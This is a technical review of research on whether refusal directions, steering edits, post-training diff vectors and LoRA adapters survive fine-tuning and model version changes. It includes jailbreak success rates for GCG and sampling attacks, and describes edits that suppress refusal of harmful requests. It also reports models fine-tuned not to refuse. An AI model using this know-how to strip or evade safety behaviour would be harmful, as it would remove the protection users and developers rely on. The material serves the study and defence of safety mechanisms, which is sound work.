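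The search had located refusal in layer 14 of the original model and in layer 13 of the medical version. They tried each direction in each layer. The table gives the ASRs for GCG and for changed sampling, with and without the chat template, which is the standard formatting around a user's message:

| Direction and layer | GCG | Sampling, no template | Sampling, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31% | 18.4% | 1.4% |
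| Original direction, layer 13 | 4% | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| Original direction, layer 14 | 20% | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuned model's direction, layer 13 | 25% | 16.4% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuned model's direction, layer 14 | 27% | 18.6% | 1.8% |

The original direction worked far better against GCG than the fine-tuned model's own, but only in the layer where refusal is located after fine-tuning. Every version of the edit slightly raised the attack success rate for changed sampling with the template. The difference r₂ − r₁, included as a control, also reduced GCG's success rate to 4% in layer 13, but it raised the rate for changed sampling with the template to 8% and the rate for plain requests from 0% to 3%.

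To explain the result, they ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through both models. Fine-tuning had made the two kinds of prompt harder to tell apart along either direction. Layer 13 also wrote about a quarter less along each direction, almost entirely because it received a weaker signal from earlier layers, not because its own weights had changed. The edit therefore compensates for damage elsewhere in the model.

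But both directions had lost about equally, so this doesn't explain why r₁ did better. The difference lay in β, which at the last token of the prompt was much larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones when the edit used r₁, but only slightly larger when it used r₂.

This result may have more to do with token position than with which model the direction came from. The search took r₁ from the last token of the prompt but r₂ from the fifth token from the end, and the edit matters most at the last token. A fairer comparison would also take the fine-tuned model's direction from the last token. All directions used the same α, so their effective strengths may have differed if their lengths did. The comparison covers only one fine-tuned model, so it's a good reason to keep and test the old direction, but not to assume it will be better.

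A refusal direction computed from a changed model may be unreliable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that the direction was very unstable when recomputed repeatedly during safety training. Adding it often failed to induce refusal, and removing it often failed to prevent refusal, so the final method uses a direction computed before training.

The other finding comes from Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, who worked with Dolphin models, which their developers had deliberately fine-tuned not to refuse. They used a rank-one edit called ROSI (Rank-One Safety Injection) on every matrix that writes into the residual stream:

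W′ = W + αŝw̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and w̄ is the average of W's rows. For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄ᵀx)ŝ to the output. Since w̄ᵀx is the average entry of Wx, the size of this addition doesn't directly depend on whether the prompt is harmful. In SPECTRA's comparison, ROSI raised false refusals by an average of 7.5 points.

When Abu Shairah and colleagues computed ŝ directly from the four Dolphin models, the edit made three of them refuse fewer harmful requests. They then recomputed ŝ with a prompt instructing the model to refuse harmful requests, and removed the instruction before testing. This time refusals rose by 22.5 to 36 points in all four models, which still complied with at least 99.4% of harmless requests. So a fine-tuned model may still contain a usable refusal direction that the standard procedure can't find.

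### Steering built in before fine-tuning

SPECTRA repairs a model after fine-tuning, whereas Glass and colleagues tested what happens when the steering is built into the weights beforehand. They applied two edits, each on its own, to five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit shortened answers by amplifying a direction for brevity, and the other made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

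They then trained all the weights in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, each model learned to reproduce 262,144 answers from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), each model wrote its own answers, and training reinforced the ones that a separate reward model scored highly.

They measured how much of the steering effect remained with a preservation score. For brevity, it is

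preservation = (L_base − L_tuned) / (L_base − L_steered)

where L is the average length of an answer in the original model, in the steered model after fine-tuning, and in the steered model before it. Steering shortened Qwen3-14B's answers from 30.8 to 17.1 tokens, and supervised fine-tuning lengthened them again to 26.8. The preservation score is therefore (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1), or 29%. A score above 100% means that answers became even shorter after fine-tuning, and a negative score means that they ended up longer than in the original model. The score for the refusal edit uses refusal rates in place of lengths.

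| Model | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, RLHF | Refusal edit, supervised | Refusal edit, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 95% | 38% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 118% | 109% | 47% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 122% | 102% | 56% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% | 113% | 15% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −3% | 96% | −4% | 89% |
| Average | 73% | 103% | 31% | 98% |

The 73% average for brevity describes none of the models well. The three Llama models kept the whole effect, SOLAR lost it, and Qwen lost most of it, though Qwen's answers were already so short that the loss was only about ten tokens.

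For the refusal edit, the average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6% after steering and rose to 61% after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning restored some refusal, which made these models safer than the edit had left them. A failing safety module would make a model less safe, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning destroys steering edits in general or that it would destroy a safety module.

The training data may explain this. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples, or roughly 260 answers, are refusals. That is a small share, but Guo and colleagues restored refusals in damaged models with as few as ten safety examples. OpenOrca has no comparable set of examples that teach long answers, and brevity lasted better. In RLHF, the reward model gave harmful answers low scores, but the training included no written refusals to imitate, and refusal barely returned.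 The results fit the idea that behaviour moves towards whatever the training rewards, whether safer or less safe.

Glass and colleagues didn't test this idea directly, which would require varying the number of refusals in the data. The RLHF runs also used different prompts than the other runs, fewer than half as many updates and a learning rate one-tenth as large, so the edits may have lasted because the training was gentler. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference in how well the edits lasted to the training method.

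The preservation score can also mislead, because it compares the fine-tuned model with the original model before any fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning without the refusal edit raised SOLAR's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the edited model ended at 62%. The edit was therefore still lowering refusals by 17 points, about 30% of its original effect, even though SOLAR's score of −4% suggests that nothing remained of it. For brevity, the published controls cover only RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning may itself have shortened the Llamas' answers, which would inflate their scores.

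### An intact edit and a changed behaviour

One might expect that refusal returned because fine-tuning undid the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices write along the steering direction d. For a matrix W, this is the length of dᵀW. The vector recovery ratio is

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_steered‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_steered‖)

Suppose the length is 10 in the original model, a brevity edit raises it to 14, and fine-tuning lowers it to 13.9. Then ρ = (13.9 − 14) / (10 − 14) = 0.025, so fine-tuning has undone 2.5% of the change. A ratio of 0 means the edit is fully in place, and 1 means the matrix writes along d as strongly as it did originally.

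The average ratio was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02. After supervised fine-tuning, the models with the refusal edit recovered 69% of the behaviour but only 1% of the strength along the direction. Across all 20 runs, the two measures were not significantly correlated (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

Fine-tuning changed the weights along d 2.9 times as much as those along a random direction. A low ratio doesn't rule out such a change, because a matrix can change what it writes along d without changing the overall length. The changes were nearly perpendicular to the original pattern of weights along d, with an average cosine of 0.071. Glass and colleagues also compared the whole weight change with the exact reverse of the edit and found that fine-tuning had cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit.

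An edit to a weight matrix can survive fine-tuning but lose its effect, because the matrix's output also depends on its input. Suppose an edit doubles a layer's output along d from 5 to 10. If fine-tuning then changes earlier layers and weakens the input so that the unedited layer would output only 2, the edited layer will output 4. Fine-tuning can also change how later layers respond to the same signal.

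SPECTRA's measurements are an example of this in the direction that matters for safety. In the medical Llama, refusal had weakened at layer 13, but that layer's weights contributed almost nothing to the change. Both papers measured only certain matrices, however, and Glass and colleagues did not trace which other parts of the model restored refusal.

An operator who finds a safety edit in the weights therefore still needs to test the model's answers. Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time where possible, because the operator can compute a new vector after fine-tuning. In SPECTRA's comparison, the newly computed vector did worse than the original on the medical Llama, so it may be worth testing both. Glass and colleagues suspect that steering along the old direction again might not affect a behaviour that has returned through other pathways, but they didn't test this.

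### The same safety edit before or after fine-tuning

Neither of these papers built a safety-increasing edit into a model and then fine-tuned it. Abu Shairah and colleagues did so in a small experiment with ROSI on Llama-2-7B-chat. They fine-tuned the model on Dolly with a LoRA adapter and measured the share of 550 harmful requests that it refused:

| Order of steps | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.8% |
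| Fine-tuning only | 82.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then the safety edit | 85.5% |
| Safety edit, then fine-tuning | 98.6% |

The edit helped far more when it was made before fine-tuning than after. The order mattered less when Safe LoRA was used to constrain the adapter. In that case, the refusal rate was 95.5% without the edit, 98.9% with the edit made after fine-tuning, and 100% with the edit made before.

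This complicates the case for attaching a module only after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning weakens the signal the module depends on. An edit made beforehand may strengthen the model's refusals enough that it still refuses after ordinary fine-tuning. The refusal rate wouldn't show this extra strength, since it was almost 100% with or without the edit.

However, the comparison may be unfair to the later repair. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't say whether they used the original model's direction for it or computed a new one from the fine-tuned model. If they computed a new one, we would expect a weak repair, given SPECTRA's results on the medical Llama. They also report only one figure for each order, on one model, and no over-refusal rates for these runs. LoRA leaves the edited weights frozen, so full fine-tuning would be a harder test.

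Safety added before fine-tuning doesn't always last, as Guo and colleagues found with their smaller set of refusals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned safety through probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, rather than through steering edits. After fine-tuning on purely benign data, one model's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the score of Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12. Two models with similar safety scores can therefore respond very differently to the same fine-tuning.

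### Reasoning vectors among related models

Steering vectors for reasoning give broader evidence on how well vectors transfer between related models, though the evidence concerns mathematical skill, not safety. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and trained one steering vector for each layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They then moved each set of vectors, unchanged, among the base (pretrained only), instruct and math variants of the same model.

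The table gives the recovery fraction, where 1 would match the receiving model's own vectors:

| Receiving model | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | own | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 0.94 | own | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 0.36 | 0.21 | own |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | own | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.55 | own | −0.34 |
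| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 0.32 | 0.05 | own |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | own | 0.28 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.74 | own | not tested |

Nearly every transfer helped, but most recovered less than half of the possible gain. The one negative fraction, −0.34, represents a loss of about one point: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 35.8% without vectors and 34.8% with transferred ones. The fraction is this large because the model's own vectors raised its score only to 38.9%.

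In all three groups, vectors from the base model worked better on the instruct model than instruct vectors did on the base model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, base vectors raised the instruct model's score from 13.4% to 23.2%, almost as high as its own vectors did (23.8%). This is consistent with SPECTRA, which also moves a direction from an earlier model to one trained further, but there is no such pattern between the base and math variants. Base vectors may transfer better because they have to rely on abilities that later training preserves, while instruct vectors can use abilities that the base model lacks.

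Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found better transfer with a single vector that reduces unproductive self-checking. It raised accuracy on a mathematics test by 17.6 points on the model it came from, and by 15.4 and 8.6 points on two other 1.5-billion-parameter models. They attribute the transfer to the models' shared architecture and similar training data. They didn't compute vectors for the other two models, so it is unknown what fraction of the gain from a model's own vector the transferred one recovers.

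The prompt's format can matter as much as the model. Sinii and colleagues obtained the 0.74 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the base model's chat template, with which the base vectors raised the score from 3.3% to 17.0%. With a different template, the same vectors left the score at about 11.7%, although vectors trained for the instruct model raised it to 26.1%. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore have come from helping the model handle an unfamiliar format. In a related experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the word "To" at the start of each answer produced about three-quarters of the gain from a vector in the last layer.

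## Llama 3.0 to 3.1 and OLMo 2: moving post-training between versions

Post-training turns a pretrained model into a chat model by teaching it to follow instructions, reason step by step and refuse harmful requests. Developers normally repeat it for each new pretrained version. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this repetition by adding the whole weight change from one version's post-training to another version. That change includes the effects of any refusal training, mixed in with everything else.

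### Adding Llama 3.0's post-training to Llama 3.1

Lin and colleagues call the weight change a diff vector. It is a task vector, and for Llama 3.0 it is

Δ₃.₀ = (Llama 3.0 8B Instruct) − (Llama 3.0 8B)

The weight changes from Llama 3.0 8B's post-training were added at full strength to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, without any further training. If two versions go through similar post-training, their weights should change in similar ways, so the resulting model should resemble Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

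The tests were GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), ARC Challenge and GPQA (school-level and graduate-level science), MMLU (a broad exam) and IFEval, which checks instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count. The recovery fractions here follow from the published scores:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | With Δ₃.₀ | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Recovery fraction |
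|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.6% | 79.8% | 86.5% | 0.78 |
| MATH | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% | 0.34 |
| ARC Challenge | 79.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 0.80 |
| GPQA | 21.9% | 32.6% | 31.3% | 1.14 |
| MMLU | 66.8% | 65.1% | 72.9% | −0.28 |
| IFEval | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 1.06 |

For GSM8K, the fraction is (79.8 − 56.6) / (86.5 − 56.6) = 0.78. The merged model did better than Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct on IFEval and GPQA. It also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test that Lin and colleagues added in the published version of the paper. On MMLU, the merged model did worse than the pretrained model.

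### Why skills seem to carry over unevenly

A low recovery fraction can mean that the update lost its effect on the new version, or that it was weak to begin with. To separate these, we can compare each update's gain on its own version with its gain on the other one. Lin and colleagues also tried the reverse transfer, from 3.1 to 3.0, which gives both comparisons (in percentage points):

| Test | 3.0's update on 3.0 | 3.0's update on 3.1 | 3.1's update on 3.1 | 3.1's update on 3.0 |
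|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.5 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| MATH | 11.5 | 10.6 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| GPQA | 9.2 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | −1.8 | −1.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| IFEval | 42.1 | 46.9 | 44.1 | 42.1 |

Llama 3.0's update raised the MATH score by 11.5 points on Llama 3.0 and by 10.6 on Llama 3.1, so almost all of the gain transferred. The fraction is only 0.34 because Meta's later post-training improved competition mathematics far more. The fraction on MMLU is negative because post-training had lowered Llama 3.0's score by 1.8 points, and the transfer reproduced that loss. In the other direction, Llama 3.1's update raised Llama 3.0's MATH score to 44.7%, well above the 28.8% of Llama 3.0 Instruct, and only the science and MMLU gains shrank noticeably.

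Researchers at Meta found the same regularity. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, predict the merged model's score as

predicted score = (new pretrained model's score) + (gain from post-training on the old version)

and report that this explains over 99% of the variation in actual scores. That figure flatters the rule somewhat, because scores on different tests run from near 0% to 95% and much of the variation is simply between easy and hard tests. The rule also fails in places. For the 70-billion-parameter models it predicts 38.7% on MATH, but the merged model scored 49.8%, almost exactly the 50.0% of the old Llama 3 Instruct. On all twelve tests at that size, the merged model was within 2.5 points of the old Instruct model. An operator who moves post-training this way should therefore expect to get roughly the old chat model back, with occasional improvements.

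Cao and colleagues used different evaluation settings from Lin and colleagues, and their scores for the 8B models give recovery fractions of 0.83 on GSM8K, 0.46 on MATH and 1.02 on IFEval. On MMLU the fraction is 0.76, compared with −0.28 from Lin and colleagues' scores. Post-training adds only a few points on MMLU, so small differences in scoring change the fraction a lot.

They also found that the weight changes from Llama 3 to its Instruct model and from Llama 3.1 to its Instruct model point in notably similar directions, which they attribute to shared training data. Shared data would hardly be enough to explain this between separately trained models, so the similarity suggests that the two versions share coordinates.

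### Five checkpoints of one model

Release names are a poor guide to how far apart two versions are, so Lin and colleagues ran a more controlled test on OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from partway through pretraining. The researchers treated five of these checkpoints as separate versions. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps into the main stage of pretraining, which used general web text. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a second stage, which used higher-quality web text and material chosen to improve science and mathematics.

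They fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, computed the five updates, and added each one to the other four checkpoints. GSM8K accuracy was:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 13.2% | 19.4% | 24.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Update from 1 | own | 26.6% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Update from 2 | 19.0% | own | 39.8% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
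| Update from 3 | 14.3% | 25.0% | own | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| Update from 4 | 11.8% | 18.0% | 22.6% | own | 77.1% |
| Update from 5 | 11.9% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 72.9% | own |
| Its own fine-tuning | 45.1% | 50.7% | 60.4% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

When applied to checkpoint 4, the update from checkpoint 5 recovered 0.75 of the possible gain, and the update from checkpoint 3 recovered 0.37. The update from checkpoint 1 cut accuracy from 64.5% to 27.5%, a recovery fraction of −3.3. An old update can therefore lower accuracy even when it comes from the same lineage and its shapes match the model's weights.

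The damage depends on the test, however. On MATH500, a set of harder problems, the same update from checkpoint 1 raised checkpoint 4's accuracy from 11.6% to 19.2%. The merged model evidently still worked, and the MATH500 result alone would have made the transfer look like a success.

### Whether connectivity explains the pattern

Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to linear mode connectivity, proposing that updates transfer best between checkpoints whose blends still work. A model with two weights shows why this might matter. It multiplies its input x by the first weight and then by the second. The old version has weights (2, 1), so it outputs 2x, and post-training adds 1 to the second weight, which makes the output 4x. Suppose there are two possible new versions, both of which also output 2x, and that the aim is again 4x:

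| New version | Output halfway to the old version | Output after adding the old update | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 1.25) | 2.03x | 3.6x | 0.80 |
| (0.5, 4) | 3.13x | 2.5x | 0.25 |

The nearby version is almost perfectly connected to the old one, and the update keeps most of its effect there. The model halfway between the old version and the distant one is badly wrong. The update has little effect in the distant version because the first weight now multiplies the update by 0.5 instead of 2. An update is fitted to the weights around it, and connectivity roughly measures how much those weights have changed.

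The OLMo results fit this account only in part. Lin and colleagues infer connectivity from how well the updates transferred and do not report measuring the barrier between checkpoints. The update from checkpoint 3 also helped checkpoint 4, while the update from checkpoint 4 slightly hurt checkpoint 3. A barrier alone would not explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

What each checkpoint still had to learn may explain this better. Fine-tuning raised checkpoint 3's score by 36 points but checkpoint 4's by only 11, since checkpoint 4 had already learned much of the mathematics in the second stage of pretraining. Checkpoint 4's update may mostly refine skills that checkpoint 3 lacks. The early updates may also be larger, which would help explain why they harm late checkpoints so much, but the paper doesn't give their sizes.

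Lin and colleagues propose that stronger models make better use of a transferred update. The best transfer fell 20 to 26 points short of native fine-tuning on the first three checkpoints, fell 2.8 points short on checkpoint 4, and beat it on checkpoint 5. But the two strong checkpoints are only 6,000 steps apart, while the weak ones are more than 300,000 apart, so these results can't separate the effect of capability from that of closeness. When the update comes from a more distant checkpoint, the strong models have no clear advantage. Checkpoint 5 recovered 0.48 of its possible gain from checkpoint 3's update, and checkpoint 3 recovered 0.43 from checkpoint 2's. Transferring an update between two weak checkpoints a few thousand steps apart would be a better test.

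Another of their experiments suggests that the type of update matters as much as the distance between checkpoints. They took the complete post-training of the finished OLMo 2 7B, which is at about the same point in pretraining as checkpoint 5, and added it to checkpoint 3. The IFEval score rose 52.6 points, from 15.7% to 68.3%, exactly the gain the same post-training had produced on the finished model. GSM8K rose by 15.8 points, compared with 18.1 on the finished model, even though checkpoint 5's mathematics-only update had not helped checkpoint 3. Instruction following seems to transfer between checkpoints that are too far apart for narrow mathematical training to transfer. However, adding the post-training to a much earlier checkpoint, which still scored at chance on MMLU, lowered its scores on most tests.

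Full weight updates have an advantage here over smaller modules, which may lose performance after even one base model update. *Heirloom* (2026) reports that copying users' LoRA adapters to an updated version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B reduced accuracy by 7.2 points.

### A transferred update as a starting point

An operator with the compute for some training can fine-tune the merged model instead of using it as it is. Lin and colleagues added each OLMo update to each of the other checkpoints and then fine-tuned the result on the same mathematics data. The models learned faster than with ordinary fine-tuning, and all 20 combinations scored higher on GSM8K, by 0.5 to 6.9 points. On MATH500, 17 of the 20 scored higher.

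Even transfers that lowered a model's score made good starting points for further training. Adding the update from checkpoint 1 lowered checkpoint 5's score from 65.5% to 19.6%, but further training raised it to 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. So a poor score right after the merge is not a reason to discard an old update if the model will be trained further.

Part of the advantage probably comes from extra training. The transferred update comes from a full fine-tuning run on the same examples, so the combined model has in effect trained on them twice. Lin and colleagues don't compare it with a model fine-tuned for twice as long. An operator who already has the old update doesn't need to repeat the first run, but the comparison doesn't show that the transfer itself adds anything beyond the extra training.

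They also tried carrying the update forward through a series of releases. At each new version, the developer adds the latest update, fine-tunes, and subtracts the new pretrained weights to get the update for the next version. On checkpoint 3, this method scored 67.0%, compared with 62.7% with only the update from ordinary fine-tuning of checkpoint 2 and 60.4% without any transfer. On checkpoints 4 and 5, the two transfer methods scored within 0.3 points of each other.

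For refusals, the extra training is a risk, because those that arrived by addition are as exposed to later fine-tuning as any others.

### Refusals after a transfer

None of these experiments measured safety. Lin and colleagues and Cao and colleagues tested mathematics, science, programming, tool use and instruction following. There appears to be no published measurement of refusals or attack success after moving Llama 3.0's post-training to Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's own safety tests, which would be suitable. They have more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language, covering harmful requests, including jailbreaks, and borderline requests that a model should answer, such as how to steal the spotlight from a friend who always acts like the main character.

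The closest evidence comes from models that others had trained further on a special subject. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) adds the difference between Llama 3 8B Instruct and its pretrained version to a medical and a financial model, both of which descend from the same pretrained Llama 3 8B. Automated classifiers judged the answers to two sets of harmful prompts:

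| Model | Safe answers, red-team prompts | Safe answers, BeaverTails | Average on its own subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 29.7% | 67.8% | 61.4% |
| Medical model with post-training added | 98.3% | 99.7% | 61.3% |
| Financial model | 53.0% | 79.7% | 74.5% |
| Financial model with post-training added | 97.9% | 99.7% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 98.8% | 99.3% | 58.1% (medical), 70.8% (financial) |

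The merged models were about as safe as Llama 3 Instruct and kept nearly all of their expertise. This is strong evidence that refusals can transfer with the rest of post-training, at least between models no further apart than these. The red-team column is more informative than the BeaverTails column, because the classifier rated 71% of the plain pretrained model's BeaverTails answers safe. The paper reports no over-refusal test, so some of the gain could come from excessive caution.

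The same method made Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder safer with little loss in programming ability, but it reduced both safety and mathematical skill in Qwen2.5-Math. The paper suggests that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes. The specialized training may also have moved the math model too far from the Instruct model. Sinii and colleagues' steering vectors also transferred poorly between the instruct and math versions of the same 7B model.

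An earlier study measured safety after further pretraining in another language. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, trained the pretrained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text and then added the difference between Llama 2's chat and pretrained versions. GPT-3.5 judged answers to 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories. The unsafe rates below are averages over the categories:

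| Order of steps | Unsafe answers | Replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining, instruction tuning | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| Chinese pretraining, chat vector added | 6.1% | 62.6% |
| Chinese pretraining, instruction tuning, chat vector added | 3.4% | 100% |
| Start from the chat model, Chinese pretraining, instruction tuning | 7.9% | 99.9% |

The first and third rows differ only in the chat vector, which cut unsafe answers by more than four-fifths while essentially every reply was in Chinese. Unsafe answers fell most on prompts involving insults, from 66.0% to 7.5%. Meta hadn't released its post-training data, so Huang and colleagues could not repeat that training on the Chinese model, and the recovery fraction is unknown.

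Their results on another model, Chinese-LLaMA-13B, are harder to interpret. With the full chat vector, only 0.7% of its answers were unsafe, but 79% of its replies were not in Chinese. With the vector at half strength, it answered in Chinese almost every time, but 16.2% of its answers were unsafe. Part of the apparent safety may have depended on switching to English, the language in which Llama 2 had learned most of its refusals. Instruction-tuning the model before adding the half-strength vector reduced unsafe answers to 0.4% and kept all replies in Chinese.

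The half-strength result also suggests that choosing the strength by skill scores alone is risky. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength of Llama 3's update between 0.5 and 1.5, skill scores changed only gradually and mostly peaked near 1. The range of strengths that preserves safety may be much narrower.

### What to expect for Llama 3.1

There is a reason to expect refusals to survive the move from 3.0 to 3.1, which appears when the sum is written in a different order:

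(3.1 pretrained) + (3.0 Instruct − 3.0 pretrained) = (3.0 Instruct) + (3.1 pretrained − 3.0 pretrained)

The merged model is Llama 3.0 Instruct plus whatever changed between the two pretrained versions. Adding that change disrupts the chat model's post-trained behavior less than training it directly on the new text would. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using a billion tokens of recent news. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on the news lowered one IFEval score from 53.4% to 41.0%. Training the pretrained model on the news and then adding the post-training gave 57.8%. Huang and colleagues' safety results show the same pattern, with 3.4% unsafe answers when the chat vector was added last and 7.9% when the chat model went through the Chinese training.

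The pretrained model may also contain part of the refusal mechanism. Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction from chat models and found that activations in the corresponding pretrained models already lay along it much more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Post-training seems to connect this existing signal to refusal. If Llama 3.1 kept the signal in the same coordinates, Llama 3.0's post-training update should be able to work with it, although nobody has checked this across the two versions.

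Even a perfect transfer would carry over only the old model's level of safety. Llama 3.0's update recovered a third of the available gain on MATH because the later post-training was better, and it would likewise recover only part of the gain in refusals if Meta had improved those. Transfer can also carry over losses, as the MMLU scores show. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish instructions and transferred that update to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which raised its score on a Turkish exam from 27.7% to 43.2%. Ordinary instruction data often weakens refusals, so the update may also have weakened them somewhat in Llama 3.1.

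## LoRA adapters when a new base model is released

A full post-training update is as large as the model itself, so many people who customize a model keep only a LoRA adapter. After the base model changes, an old adapter may fail to load, or it may load but work less well. The experiments on this problem used adapters for ordinary tasks, such as classifying texts or solving mathematics problems, and none measured safety.

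### Apple's on-device models

Apple's phones and computers include a language model that all apps share, and in the OS 26 generation developers could add their own LoRA adapters to it. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit contained the files of one system model, and developers had to train a separate adapter for each model version. An adapter took up about 160 MB, so Apple advised developers to keep all the versions on a server and have each device download only the one that matched its model. The system refused to load an adapter made for a different model version.

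Developers had to repeat this work often. *Heirloom* reports that Apple's model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. The toolkit released for OS 26 was the last. A developer who asked for an OS 27 version in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* was told that Apple no longer supported adapters as of OS 27.

Refusing to load an old adapter is inconvenient, but it alerts the developer to the mismatch immediately. Apple listed making the model follow a specific policy among the reasons to train an adapter, so some of these adapters may have served a safety purpose. For those, a refusal to load helps only if the app then stops or alerts someone, because an app that continues with the plain system model runs without the protection. Most open-weight software checks only whether the matrices have the right shapes, so an adapter for an earlier version can load without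 an error and work poorly.

### Copying an adapter after further pretraining

Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*, made the case for simply copying the old adapter. Write θ′ for the updated base model, Δ for the adapter trained on the old model, and Δ′ for an adapter trained afresh on the new one. Then

θ′ + Δ′ = (θ′ + Δ) + (Δ′ − Δ)

The left side is the model that retraining would produce, and the first bracket is the model that copying produces. Khan and colleagues argue that the last term is negligible, because both adapters have low rank while the model's weight matrices mostly have full rank. For an adapter trained on yes-or-no reading questions, they measured the last term's overall size at 0.21, compared with 16.80 for the weights of the copied model. Across four tasks, the weights were on average 136 times larger than the last term.

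This compares the leftover term with the model's weights, when it should be compared with the adapter. An adapter is always tiny next to the weights it modifies, so the same reasoning would make the adapter itself negligible, even though it changes the model's behaviour a great deal. If Δ and Δ′ were equally large and perpendicular, each would need a size of only 0.21/√2, or about 0.15, to leave a difference of 0.21. So the ratio can't rule out that the old adapter and the retrained one have nothing in common.

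Like the steering edits that Glass and colleagues built into models, an adapter can stay intact and still lose its effect if the base model's update changes the inputs that the adapter's layers receive. A better argument for the adapter's survival would be that it and the update are nearly perpendicular, like the task vectors that Ilharco and colleagues compared in image models, so adding one hardly disturbs the other. But this argument also concerns only the weights.

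The experiments are more convincing than the theory. To imitate a new release, Khan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further on OpenOrca, the instruction dataset that Glass and colleagues also used, and then added adapters fitted to the original Mistral. Their headline gains compare the result with the updated model without any adapter. That is a weak baseline, since even a badly damaged adapter should beat a model that has had no training on the task. However, they also trained new adapters on the updated model for comparison, which makes it possible to calculate recovery fractions:

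| Task | Updated model, no adapter | Old adapter copied | New adapter | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 87.5% | 90.2% | 90.7% | 0.87 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 82.9% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 0.99 |
| Recognizing paraphrases (MRPC) | 74.8% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 0.97 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 75.1% | 89.2% | 89.9% | 0.95 |
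| Resolving ambiguous words (WinoGrande) | 75.1% | 85.0% | 86.1% | 0.91 |
| Resolving pronouns (WNLI) | 57.7% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 1.04 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 15.2% | 41.3% | 35.0% | 1.32 |

The copied adapters kept nearly all their benefit, and merging one took about 30 seconds of computing, compared with some 40 GPU-hours to train an adapter for film reviews. But the update was mild, because the researchers made it with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, which could change the base model's weights in only a limited number of directions. They repeated the test after training all of Mistral's weights on OpenOrca. The old adapters again improved every score, but the researchers report no results for retrained adapters to compare against. OpenOrca also consists of instructions with answers, which are much closer to the tasks in the table than the general text used for most of a new model's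 pretraining.

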